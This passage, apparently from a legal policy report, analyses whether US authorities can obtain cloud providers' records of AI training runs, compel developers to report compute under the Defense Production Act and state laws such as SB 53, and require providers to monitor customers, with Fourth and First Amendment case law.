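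The FBI could reply that a rented server is useless unless the customer can communicate with it. Courts have also read the definition broadly. In a chapter published by the law firm Alston & Bird, Peter Swire wrote that the definition can cover firms that provide communications only to their own employees. A large cloud provider also usually sells email or messaging along with chips, and the FBI could argue that section 2709 applies to the whole company. The section probably covers the communication services but not the chip rental, because courts usually classify a provider service by service. The dispute matters little in practice to a customer who uses both, since the two accounts are likely to have the same name and address.

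The FBI may learn more from the customer's bank, because another of the five statutes covers financial records. It could use the payments to make a rough estimate of chip-hours, as it could with an ordinary subpoena to the bank, and the bank could not object under the SCA.

### Section 702 and foreign customers' data

Section 702 let the government collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies, without a court order for each target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote a certification that set out the rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the collected communications. If the surveillance court approved the certification, the government could send providers directives for up to a year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

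The target had to be a non-US person whom officials reasonably believed to be outside the country. Most companies incorporated in the United States count as US persons, so the government couldn't target the example's customer if it were an ordinary Delaware corporation. It could target a company in Shanghai that rented the same chips, even if the chips were in Virginia. If that company signed the contract through a Delaware subsidiary, officials could target its foreign managers in Shanghai, but not as a pretext for collecting the subsidiary's communications.

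The government also collects the target's communications with Americans, so an American engineer who helped the Shanghai company with its training run could appear in the database without ever having been a target. The FBI can search these communications for a particular American without a warrant. By the FBI's count, such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

Apple's transparency report lists stored files, device backups, subscriber information and connection records among the things a FISA order can require. By analogy, a cloud provider might have to produce a foreign customer's code, model weights and job logs. Section 702 applied despite other laws, so the provider couldn't use the SCA to refuse. The records would still have to be foreign intelligence information covered by a certification the court had approved. The public can't tell whether foreign AI development qualifies,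 because the government hasn't published the March 2026 order.

### The 2024 definition of a provider

FISA's definition of a covered provider was always broader than the one for national security letters. It included remote computing services, so a company that rents out chips probably fell within section 702 from the start. The company that won in 2022 must have offered a service the court considered different. The government appealed, and the court of review affirmed the ruling in 2023, according to *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order*, an official summary. Both published opinions are redacted, but the *New York Times* reported that the case concerned data centers for cloud computing.

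In April 2024 Congress responded with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. Until then, the catch-all category had covered only communication service providers with access to the communications themselves. Section 25 extended it to any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. ZwillGen had concluded that similar wording in an earlier draft appeared to cover data centers, colocation companies (which house other companies' servers), business landlords and hotels. The final version exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities, but not data centers or commercial landlords.

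The Brennan Center (2024) and 24 other organizations argued that the new wording could cover almost any American business, since nearly all provide some service and have access to phones, computers or wifi routers. A business that couldn't isolate a target's messages might have to give the National Security Agency direct access to its equipment. They said the administration had chosen vague language to avoid naming data centers, because the type of provider in the court case was classified.

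Attorney General Merrick Garland (2024) called the change technical and narrowly tailored. In a letter that Garland endorsed, the Justice Department replied that the rules on targets hadn't changed, so the government still couldn't target a business, home or church inside the United States. The department also committed to use the definition only for the type of provider in the court case, to give Congress a classified list of those companies, and to report any use every six months. The Senate Intelligence Committee recorded the same understanding in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024).

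The reply about targets doesn't address much of the criticism, which was about whom the government could force to help. The commitment does, but as the Brennan Center pointed out, it doesn't bind later administrations. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the committee, conceded that the provision "could have been drafted better" and promised to work on narrowing it. Two years later, Americans for Prosperity (2026) was still asking Congress to reverse it.

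The dispute over breadth makes little difference for data centers. If the *Times* was right, the provision was aimed at them, so the government could send them directives without breaking its promise. The landlord in the example would probably have had a good defense before April 2024 but a weak one afterward. A directive to the landlord would most likely seek access to a foreign tenant's network traffic. The meter readings would be a less obvious target, and the government would have to explain how collecting them fit the rules the court had approved.

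### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, when an automatic repeal removed all of FISA's Title VII, including the 2024 definition. President Trump had signed a short extension on April 30 (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 4465 Signed into Law*, 2026), but the House failed to pass another on June 11 (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026).

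Collection under Section 702 continues despite its repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders, authorizations and directives stay in force until they expire, and that Title VII still governs them. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March, so collection can run until March 17, 2027. Providers that comply also remain protected from lawsuits.

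Some lawmakers feared that companies would stop cooperating while they tested the lapse in court, but *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) found that people on all sides expected such challenges to fail. In 2008 the surveillance court enforced a directive that the government had issued under an earlier law before that law expired. A data center operator that received its first directive after June 12 would have a stronger argument, because the transition rule protects directives the government had already issued. The government would answer that the rule also preserves the March authorization, and with it the power to enlist providers, which the 2008 ruling doesn't settle.

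Congress had not renewed section 702 by December 4, 2026. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress takes office. One pending bill would extend the old law unchanged, which would bring back the 2024 definition. Another would narrow the definition and require a warrant to search for Americans' communications.

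After March 17, without a renewal, the government will generally need a court order for each target. It would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. An AI laboratory that a foreign government directs and controls could meet that test. A private foreign company probably wouldn't meet it merely by renting many chips.

### What remains of the business-records power

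Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, let the FBI ask the surveillance court to order anyone to produce "any tangible things" relevant to certain national security investigations. Those things could have included a cloud provider's invoices and telemetry. The provider might have objected that the SCA didn't allow the disclosure, but in 2008 the surveillance court rejected a similar objection to orders for telephone records.

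Section 215 expired on March 15, 2020, and the law returned to its narrower form from before 2001. Under that law, the FBI can now get orders for records from only four kinds of business: common carriers, public accommodation facilities, physical storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. It must also give specific facts that provide reason to believe the records concern a foreign power or its agent.

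A cloud provider fits none of these categories. The statute defines a "common carrier" as a business that transports people or property, which leaves out internet companies. The categories do cover a freight company that delivered the chips and a warehouse that stored them, so the power may be more useful for tracing hardware than for measuring its use. The FBI could try to treat a data center landlord as a physical storage facility, since the term covers businesses that provide space for goods. The landlord would reply that its tenants operate their servers in the building rather than merely store them.

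The expired version still applies to investigations that began before March 15, 2020, and to offenses or potential offenses that began or occurred before that date. Counterintelligence investigations of foreign governments can last many years. If the FBI linked the example's customer to an investigation it opened in 2018, it could still ask the court for the provider's invoices and telemetry.

### Why foreign customers depend on statutes

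Most foreign customers abroad have no Fourth Amendment claim against any of these demands. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), American drug agents working with Mexican police had searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't apply, reasoning that "the people" it protects are those who belong to the national community or have developed a sufficient connection with the country.

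A foreign cloud customer could point out that the search in that case took place in Mexico, whereas its data is on a machine in Virginia. Lower courts have given that difference little weight. In *United States v. Mohamud* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the government didn't need a warrant to collect a foreigner's emails under section 702, even though it collected them in the United States, because the target was abroad. A foreign company with offices and employees in the United States could argue that it has a sufficient connection to the country, but a 90-day rental contract would be much weaker evidence of one.

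The SCA doesn't distinguish between American and foreign customers. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the statute protected an Indian citizen's emails on Microsoft's servers in the United States, because it covers "any person." The case was a civil dispute about contents, but section 2703's rules for records also refer to a "subscriber" or "customer" without mentioning nationality. So a prosecutor who wants the Shanghai company's telemetry from an American provider still needs a 2703(d) order or a warrant.

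An intelligence agency without a criminal case can't get that order. It would have to use FISA, or perhaps the President's emergency economic powers, though how those powers interact with the SCA is disputed. Congress could also end the foreign customer's protection by repealing the SCA, while an American customer would keep any constitutional claim to its code and model weights.

### Secrecy orders

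An ordinary gag order under the SCA needs a judge's approval. The FBI can impose a gag order with a national security letter without that approval if a senior official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The provider may still tell its lawyers and the employees who need to know to comply.

A provider can challenge the demand and the gag separately under 18 U.S.C. § 3511. A federal judge can narrow or cancel the demand if it is unreasonable, oppressive or unlawful. A company that rents out only chips could use this procedure to argue that section 2709 doesn't cover it. To contest the gag, the provider can notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court to keep the gag in place. The judge must keep it in place if there is reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the listed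 harms. The provider must stay silent in the meantime.

Congress adopted this procedure in 2015, after a federal appeals court found constitutional defects in an earlier version. The phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare argued that the revised rules still violated the First Amendment, but the Ninth Circuit upheld them in 2017. The FBI must review each gag three years after it opens a full investigation and again when it closes the investigation. A customer might therefore eventually learn of a letter, but long after the provider complied.

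Directives under section 702 are also secret, and a provider can challenge them in the surveillance court. A judge initially reviews the challenge within five days of receiving it and, if it isn't frivolous, normally rules within 30 days of that review. Providers can win there, as the unnamed company did in 2022. They can publicly report the number of national security demands they receive only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499.

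Customers are much less likely to get a hearing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was collecting their communications or was certain to do so. A cloud customer would face the same obstacle unless the government used the information against it in a legal proceeding, in which case FISA generally requires the government to notify the customer.

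## Can the government require companies to report their own training runs?

The government can probably require companies to report their own training runs if a statute authorizes the report and the report covers a limited set of facts. The Defense Production Act arguably gives the President enough authority already, but no federal rule now uses it for this purpose. California requires large AI developers to report on safety, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027, but neither state requires developers to disclose how much computing they used. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) does not prevent such a requirement, because developers would be reporting their own work and not a customer's.

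### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could direct industry to meet military needs. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) allows the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," to obtain information from any person, require reports and recordkeeping, and inspect records and premises, as long as this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises it.

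Officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, and confirm that no other responsible agency already has adequate data. Willfully disobeying a rule issued under section 705 is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a large AI company, but the prison term might worry its executives.

Under Section 705(d), if a company requests confidential treatment for information it submits, or the President considers the information confidential, officials may not publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same criminal penalties. The clause restricts disclosure of the information but not its use, so it doesn't clearly stop BIS from consulting a company's training-run report when that company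 applies for an export license.

### What BIS proposed in 2024

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 instructed the Commerce Department to use this power on AI developers. In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning the most capable models. That September, it proposed permanent reporting requirements in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

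Either of two activities would have triggered a report. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster whose machines were networked at more than 300 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training. A cluster just above that line, running at 40% of its peak, would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days:

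10^26 operations ÷ (10^20 operations per second × 0.40) = 2.5 million seconds

The company in the earlier example would have crossed only the training-run threshold. Its 32,768 chips could perform about 3.3 × 10^19 operations per second, a third of the cluster threshold, but at 40% utilization its run used just over 10^26 operations. The proposal also covered planned runs, so the company would have had to predict its utilization, and a cautious company would have reported anyway.

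Every quarter, companies would have had to email BIS a notice of any reportable activity planned for the next six months. The notices would have been due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. If the company in the example had planned to start training on June 1, it would have had to notify BIS by April 15. BIS would then have sent questions, with answers due in 30 days. Answers to questions sent on April 20 would have been due on May 20, before training began. BIS could have followed up with clarifying questions, with answers due in seven days, and could have returned incomplete filings for correction within 14 days. A company that stopped all reportable activity would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

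Most of the questions concerned safety and security. BIS planned to cover four topics:

- training activities, current and planned, and how the company protected them from attack
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave
- anything else relevant to the model's safety and reliability or to national security

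None of these topics explicitly includes the number of operations. BIS would have learned from the first notification that a run exceeded 10^26, but not by how much. It could have asked for the figure, because the list of topics was not exhaustive. The executive order separately required owners of large clusters to report their location and total computing power.

The proposal applied to Americans, to companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. A subsidiary incorporated in London isn't a branch, so an American company could perhaps have avoided reporting by having such a subsidiary train its model abroad. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, Chaudhry (2024) urged BIS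 to go further and create a registry of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for employees to report concerns.

### Does section 705 stretch that far?

BIS argued that manufacturers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military use. The government also wanted to know what dangerous capabilities the developers had found, so that the defense industry could prepare for adversaries with similar models.

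A developer could agree that counting the companies that can train large models is a normal part of studying an industry, but argue that collecting the results of every test for biological weapons risks looks more like safety regulation, which section 705 doesn't mention. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this objection some support when it announced the proposal. It called the reports vital for ensuring that the technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability," although the proposal set no such standards. A developer could also object that a quarterly report with no end date isn't a study.

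The government would answer that section 705 authorizes "reports" as well as studies and leaves their necessity to the President's discretion. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but they still respect discretion that Congress has expressly granted. The Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic importance, but requiring 15 companies to answer questions is unlikely to count as such a power. A court would probably have upheld the notifications and the cluster reports. The safety questions were more open to challenge, particularly the last one, which covered almost any risk to national security.

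No court had to decide the question, because BIS never finalized the proposal and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The revocation left the statutory power to collect the reports in place, so a later order could revive them without action by Congress. BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defense, Newsroom America reported.

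### An Act that keeps expiring

Section 705 is part of the Defense Production Act, a temporary law. Congress has reauthorized the act at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, and let it lapse in October and November 2025. Congress later extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extended it again, to December 11. President Trump signed the funding package on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

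The Act is therefore in force in early December 2026, but it will expire within days unless Congress extends it again. In October, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* described the administration's plan to use it to increase fuel production. Palmer (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed a longer extension, until September 30, 2031.

A lapse in the Act wouldn't immediately end the reporting power. The Congressional Research Service doesn't list Section 705 as one of the Act's four permanent provisions, but the section lasts while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter." If the Act expired on December 11, BIS could still demand information until December 2028. A company might argue that the information must help to administer the Act, and that little would be left to administer once the Act's main powers had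 ended. That argument would get stronger the longer the lapse continued.

### What developers have to report now

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

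SB 53 covers models based on the amount of computing used to train them, but developers don't have to report that amount. A reader of a report filed under the law can infer that the model took more than 10^26 operations, but not how many more. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning and other major modifications to the original training run, so it covers a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune. BIS proposed to count each "training run," and might not have added the two together.

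New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53, and it has the same computing and revenue thresholds as that law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Like SB 53, RAISE is about safety and doesn't require developers to report the computing they use.

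Federal proposals have so far not created a duty to report training runs. In December 2025, President Trump directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The order didn't itself require any company to report or specify whether a standard should include compute. In March 2026, the White House published recommendations for AI legislation. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework*, they favor preempting state AI laws and oppose creating a federal body to make AI rules. If Congress followed that advice, it could eliminate the state reports without replacing them.

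The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join an Energy Department testing program. The department could demand code, training data, model weights and details of the training, which could easily include the amount of computing used.

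In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. None of these safety measures is a requirement to report how much computing a company uses. But the government can't block a training run it doesn't know about, so the power to block training would in practice require companies to give notice before they start.

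| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Role of compute | Safety information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Threshold only | Risk plans, assessments and incidents |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Threshold only | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports |
| BIS proposal | Never finalized | Threshold; BIS could also have asked for amounts | Security measures and test results |
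| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not enacted | Threshold; the Energy Department could demand training details | Government testing before release |
| Amodei's proposals | Not enacted | None specified, though blocking a run requires notice of it | Assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators |

### Bank reports and required records

The closest Supreme Court precedent for a training-run report is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 allowed the Treasury to make banks keep records of customers' transactions and report large ones. Treasury rules required banks to report cash deposits and withdrawals over $10,000, along with the customer's identity. Bankers, a bank and several customers sued, arguing among other things that the reports were unreasonable searches.

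The Court upheld the rules by six votes to three. Making a bank keep records was not a search, because the government had to use some other legal process to see them. The reports did give information directly to the government, but the Court found them reasonable because they covered a defined kind of transaction, the bank was a party to each one, and Congress had grounds for thinking that large cash payments were often connected with crime. The Court relied on *Morton Salt*, which had also upheld an order to file reports, for the principle that a corporation has no unqualified right to conduct its affairs in secret.

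Requiring developers to report training runs looks at least as reasonable as the reporting requirement in the bankers' case. A developer conducts the training run itself, rather than just being a party to it, and the 10^26 threshold, like the $10,000 one, excludes nearly everyone. A developer would also be reporting on itself, while the bankers' case involved information about customers.

*California Bankers* doesn't permit every reporting requirement, however. Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, whose votes were needed for the six-justice majority, wrote separately that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records can reveal a person's activities and beliefs. An AI company's records would raise a different concern, but requiring the company to report every experiment its researchers ran would test the same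 limit.

The government might also invoke the required-records doctrine from *Shapiro v. United States* (1948). Shapiro, a fruit wholesaler, had to keep sales records under wartime price controls, and prosecutors used them against him. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination didn't protect records that a valid regulation required him to keep. Later cases limited the doctrine to regulatory programs seeking records of a kind that a business customarily keeps and that have taken on a public character.

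Corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, so the required records doctrine would matter mainly to an individual developer who had trained a model without incorporating. The doctrine also doesn't settle the Fourth Amendment question. The hotels in *Patel* didn't dispute their duty to keep guest registers, but they still won their challenge to on-demand police inspections. A law requiring developers to log their training runs would similarly not give officials a right to read the log whenever they liked.

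### Is AI development a closely regulated industry?

If AI development were a closely regulated industry, inspectors might be able to enter a developer's offices and examine its logs without a warrant or precompliance review. The leading case is *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his record of the vehicles he had bought. He had neither, so they searched the yard under a state law that allowed such inspections and found stolen cars.

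The Supreme Court upheld the search, reasoning that the owner of a closely regulated business has a reduced expectation of privacy. But it set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. And the law must be an adequate substitute for a warrant, by making clear to owners that they are subject to inspection and by limiting the time, place and scope of inspections.

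In *Patel*, the majority counted only four industries that the Court had treated as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard. It refused to add hotels because running one does not inherently pose a clear and significant risk to the public. It also reasoned that ordinary licensing, tax and hygiene rules do not make an industry closely regulated, since almost every business must follow such rules.

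The risks of AI development make a stronger case for treating it as a closely regulated industry than the risks of hotels do. The tests BIS asked about in 2024 concerned whether models could help people make biological weapons or find and exploit flaws in software. The industry's newness doesn't rule this out either. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless inspections of mines, the Court observed that if a long history of regulation were essential, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify.

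But a court today would probably conclude that AI development isn't closely regulated. Developers don't need a license to train a model, and no inspectors visit them regularly. SB 53 is less than a year old and relies mostly on documents that the companies write themselves. The federal government would also find it awkward to argue that AI is closely regulated while the White House opposes creating a new rulemaking body for it.

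Congress could change that answer by creating a licensing system with regular inspections. The law would still have to meet the conditions in *Burger*, and necessity might be the hardest to meet. A junkyard owner can get rid of stolen parts overnight, so inspectors need to arrive unannounced. A 90-day training run on tens of thousands of chips leaves traces with the cloud provider, the landlord and the electricity utility, which makes an unannounced visit harder to justify. The government could reply that the developer alone holds the detailed logs and can delete them in seconds.

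None of this affects an ordinary reporting rule. The reporting requirements in *California Bankers*, decided 13 years before *Burger*, were valid whether or not banks were closely regulated in the *Burger* sense. The exception would matter more for a proposal like Amodei's to place evaluators inside companies. Even then, Congress might avoid the issue by providing a way for evaluators to get a warrant if a company refused to let them in.

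### How much can a reporting rule demand?

*Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019) shows how a reporting rule can fail. In 2018 New York City passed an ordinance requiring home-rental platforms to report every month on all their short-term rentals in the city. The reports had to include each host's name and contact details, the address, the number of nights rented and the fees. A platform that left out a listing faced a fine of at least $1,500. The city wanted the data to find illegal hotels.

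A federal judge in Manhattan blocked the ordinance before it took effect. He found that the platforms had their own Fourth Amendment interest in the records, partly because competitors would value them, and that the city's demand was probably an unreasonable search. The ordinance required records on every host indefinitely, with no reason to suspect most of them, and gave the platforms no precompliance review. The city and Airbnb settled in 2020, so no appeals court ruled on the decision, and the city narrowed the reports and made them quarterly. The decision doesn't bind other judges, but it is the most detailed application of *Patel* to a standing demand for business data.

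Courts have disagreed about whether the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 federal law against money laundering, violates the Fourth Amendment. The Act required about 32 million companies, most of them small, to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan held that this was unconstitutional because the Act demanded personal information from a vast number of people whom the government had no reason to suspect. In December 2025, in a case from Alabama, the Eleventh Circuit rejected a Fourth Amendment challenge to the Act and reversed a lower court's ruling that Congress had no power to pass it. By then the dispute had lost much of its practical importance, because the Treasury had exempted American companies from reporting in March 2025.

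Whether a reporting rule is valid evidently depends more on what each company must hand over than on how many companies the rule covers. The Corporate Transparency Act covered far more businesses than New York's ordinance, yet it survived in the only one of these cases to produce an appeals court ruling. An ownership report contains a few facts about the company and rarely changes, whereas the rental platforms would have had to give the city much of their customer database every month.

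A quarterly notice that a developer plans a run of more than 10^26 operations is close to an ownership report, and it covers at most a few dozen companies. Adding the number of operations, the dates and the location of the chips would make little difference. A rule requiring developers to upload all their job logs each month would be closer to New York's ordinance, and a developer could argue that the logs revealed its research strategy. Its objection would be weaker than Airbnb's, because the logs would describe its own conduct rather than that of thousands of customers.

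*Airbnb* and *California Bankers* are harder to reconcile on precompliance review. The Court upheld the rules in *California Bankers* even though the banks had no special procedure for objecting before they filed. *Patel* didn't overrule that decision, but the judge in *Airbnb* still considered the lack of review a serious defect. A developer that objected to a federal reporting rule could ask a court to block it before the first deadline, as Airbnb did. An agency could reduce the risk of losing such a challenge by writing a procedure for objections into the rule, which would add little work when only a few companies have to file.

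### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, so a developer could argue that a required training-run report is compelled speech. Lu analyzed this argument for cloud providers reporting on their customers, and most of the analysis also applies to developers reporting on themselves.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech, and few laws survive it. They are more lenient with some commercial disclosures under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In that case, the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to explain in their advertisements that clients who lost might still owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome.

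A count of operations fits that description. Lu concludes that a report of when a training run took place and how much computing it used would probably count as factual and uncontroversial. The count may be only an estimate, and people can disagree about method. BIS had to specify, for instance, that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. But once a rule fixes the method, the count is right or wrong regardless of the developer's views on AI policy. The burden is also small. BIS estimated that its whole proposal, including the safety questions, would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies.

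Describing what a model could do requires judgment. Whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, for example, depends on who is using it, what other tools they have and how much help counts. Lu argues that a duty to make such judgments may not be purely factual, and would then face stricter scrutiny. One case Lu cites concerned California's attempt to require cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller. The Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that the warnings were controversial because there was no strong scientific consensus that glyphosate causes cancer. Experts disagree at least as much about the dangers of AI models.

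Many safety reports fall between fact and judgment. "The model completed 14 of 20 hacking tasks" is a fact about a test, while "The model poses a catastrophic risk" is a judgment that a developer might strongly disagree with. The BIS proposal covered both, since it included test results and "risks that present concerns to U.S. national security." SB 53 reduces the problem by letting large developers describe their assessments in their own words, but it still makes them publish their views on a disputed subject.

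A developer challenging SB 53 would probably rely on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to tell the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and ordered the lower court to block that part of the law. California could respond that a developer's safety assessment describes its own product, whereas X had to take positions on politically charged categories of other people's speech.

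*X Corp.* also raises doubt about whether the lenient test applies to compute reports, because a report to the government might not be commercial speech. That reading is probably too broad, since companies file tax returns, pollution data and securities reports every year, and courts have rarely seen a First Amendment problem in them. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to disclosing its holdings confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and emphasized that the public would not see them.

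Confidentiality therefore helps the government by reducing the harm to a company's trade secrets and by making the report look less like a compelled public statement. A compute report under section 705 would be confidential, while much of what SB 53 requires is public by design. An agency could also put the count of operations and the questions about dangerous capabilities in separate rules, so that a court could block the questions and leave the count in place.

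## Can cloud providers be made to watch their customers for the government?

The government can probably require cloud providers to check who their customers are, but it would have much more trouble requiring them to inspect what those customers are doing. Unlike a developer reporting its own training run, a provider would be disclosing someone else's information. If the government compels a provider to search a customer's private data, the Fourth Amendment applies as if officials had done the search themselves. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) also restricts what covered providers can tell the government about their customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring providers to check the identities of foreign customers and report their large training runs. It appears to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the proposal.

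### When a private search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private companies. If a provider goes through a customer's files for its own reasons, the police usually don't need a warrant to look at what it found, as long as they don't learn more than the provider did. This rule, called the private search doctrine, doesn't apply when the company is acting as the government's agent.

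In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railroad workers. Some rules required railroads to test crews after serious accidents. Others allowed but did not require railroads to test workers who had broken certain safety rules. The Court rejected the government's argument that these optional tests were private, holding that the government had encouraged them strongly enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply. The rules overrode state laws and union contracts that prevented testing, gave the government a right to some of the results, and barred workers who refused a test from working.

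The railroad workers still lost because the Court held that both kinds of test were reasonable without a warrant. It reasoned that the tests were meant to prevent accidents rather than to prosecute anyone, and that railroad workers already expected close regulation. A provider's monitoring could likewise count as a government search and still be lawful.

Lower courts use their own tests to decide when a company is a government agent. Lu reports that the Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own purposes. The First Circuit also considers how much control the government had. In the Sixth and Eighth Circuits, a company is an agent if it performed a public function, if the government compelled the search, or if the two cooperated closely enough.

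Companies have easily shown that they had their own reasons for searching. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose for scanning its platform for child sexual abuse material. A cloud provider could similarly argue that it monitors customers to enforce its rules against illegal use. That argument would be less convincing if the provider had started monitoring only because a new law required it.

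### What the child-abuse-material cases decided

Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to the police. The law doesn't require providers to search for this material, but many do, using software that reduces each file to a short code called a hash and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images.

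In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not acting as a government agent when its software flagged two files attached to a Kentucky man's emails. Google had chosen to scan for such files, although the law required it to report any it found.

The appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open the files a provider reports. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email, and an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four images. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was part of the government or at least its agent, and that its search went beyond AOL's. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that an investigator needed a warrant to open four images that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. The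 Sixth Circuit had held the opposite in *Miller*, reasoning that hash matching was so reliable that the detective who opened the files learned nothing new.

The Fourth Circuit sided with the Ninth in *United States v. Lowers* (2026). According to ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026), the court held that police searched unlawfully when they opened files from the defendant's Google Drive without a warrant. His conviction stood because the link between that search and the evidence used against him was too remote. ZwillGen counts the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits on one side of the split and the Fifth and Sixth on the other.

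Even the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would be hard to extend to AI training. A hash match means that a file is almost certainly a copy of an image someone has already identified. A classifier like the one described earlier only estimates what kind of work the chips are doing, sometimes misclassifies other work as training, and doesn't show what the model can do. Officials who opened a customer's code after such a flag would learn much that the provider didn't know.

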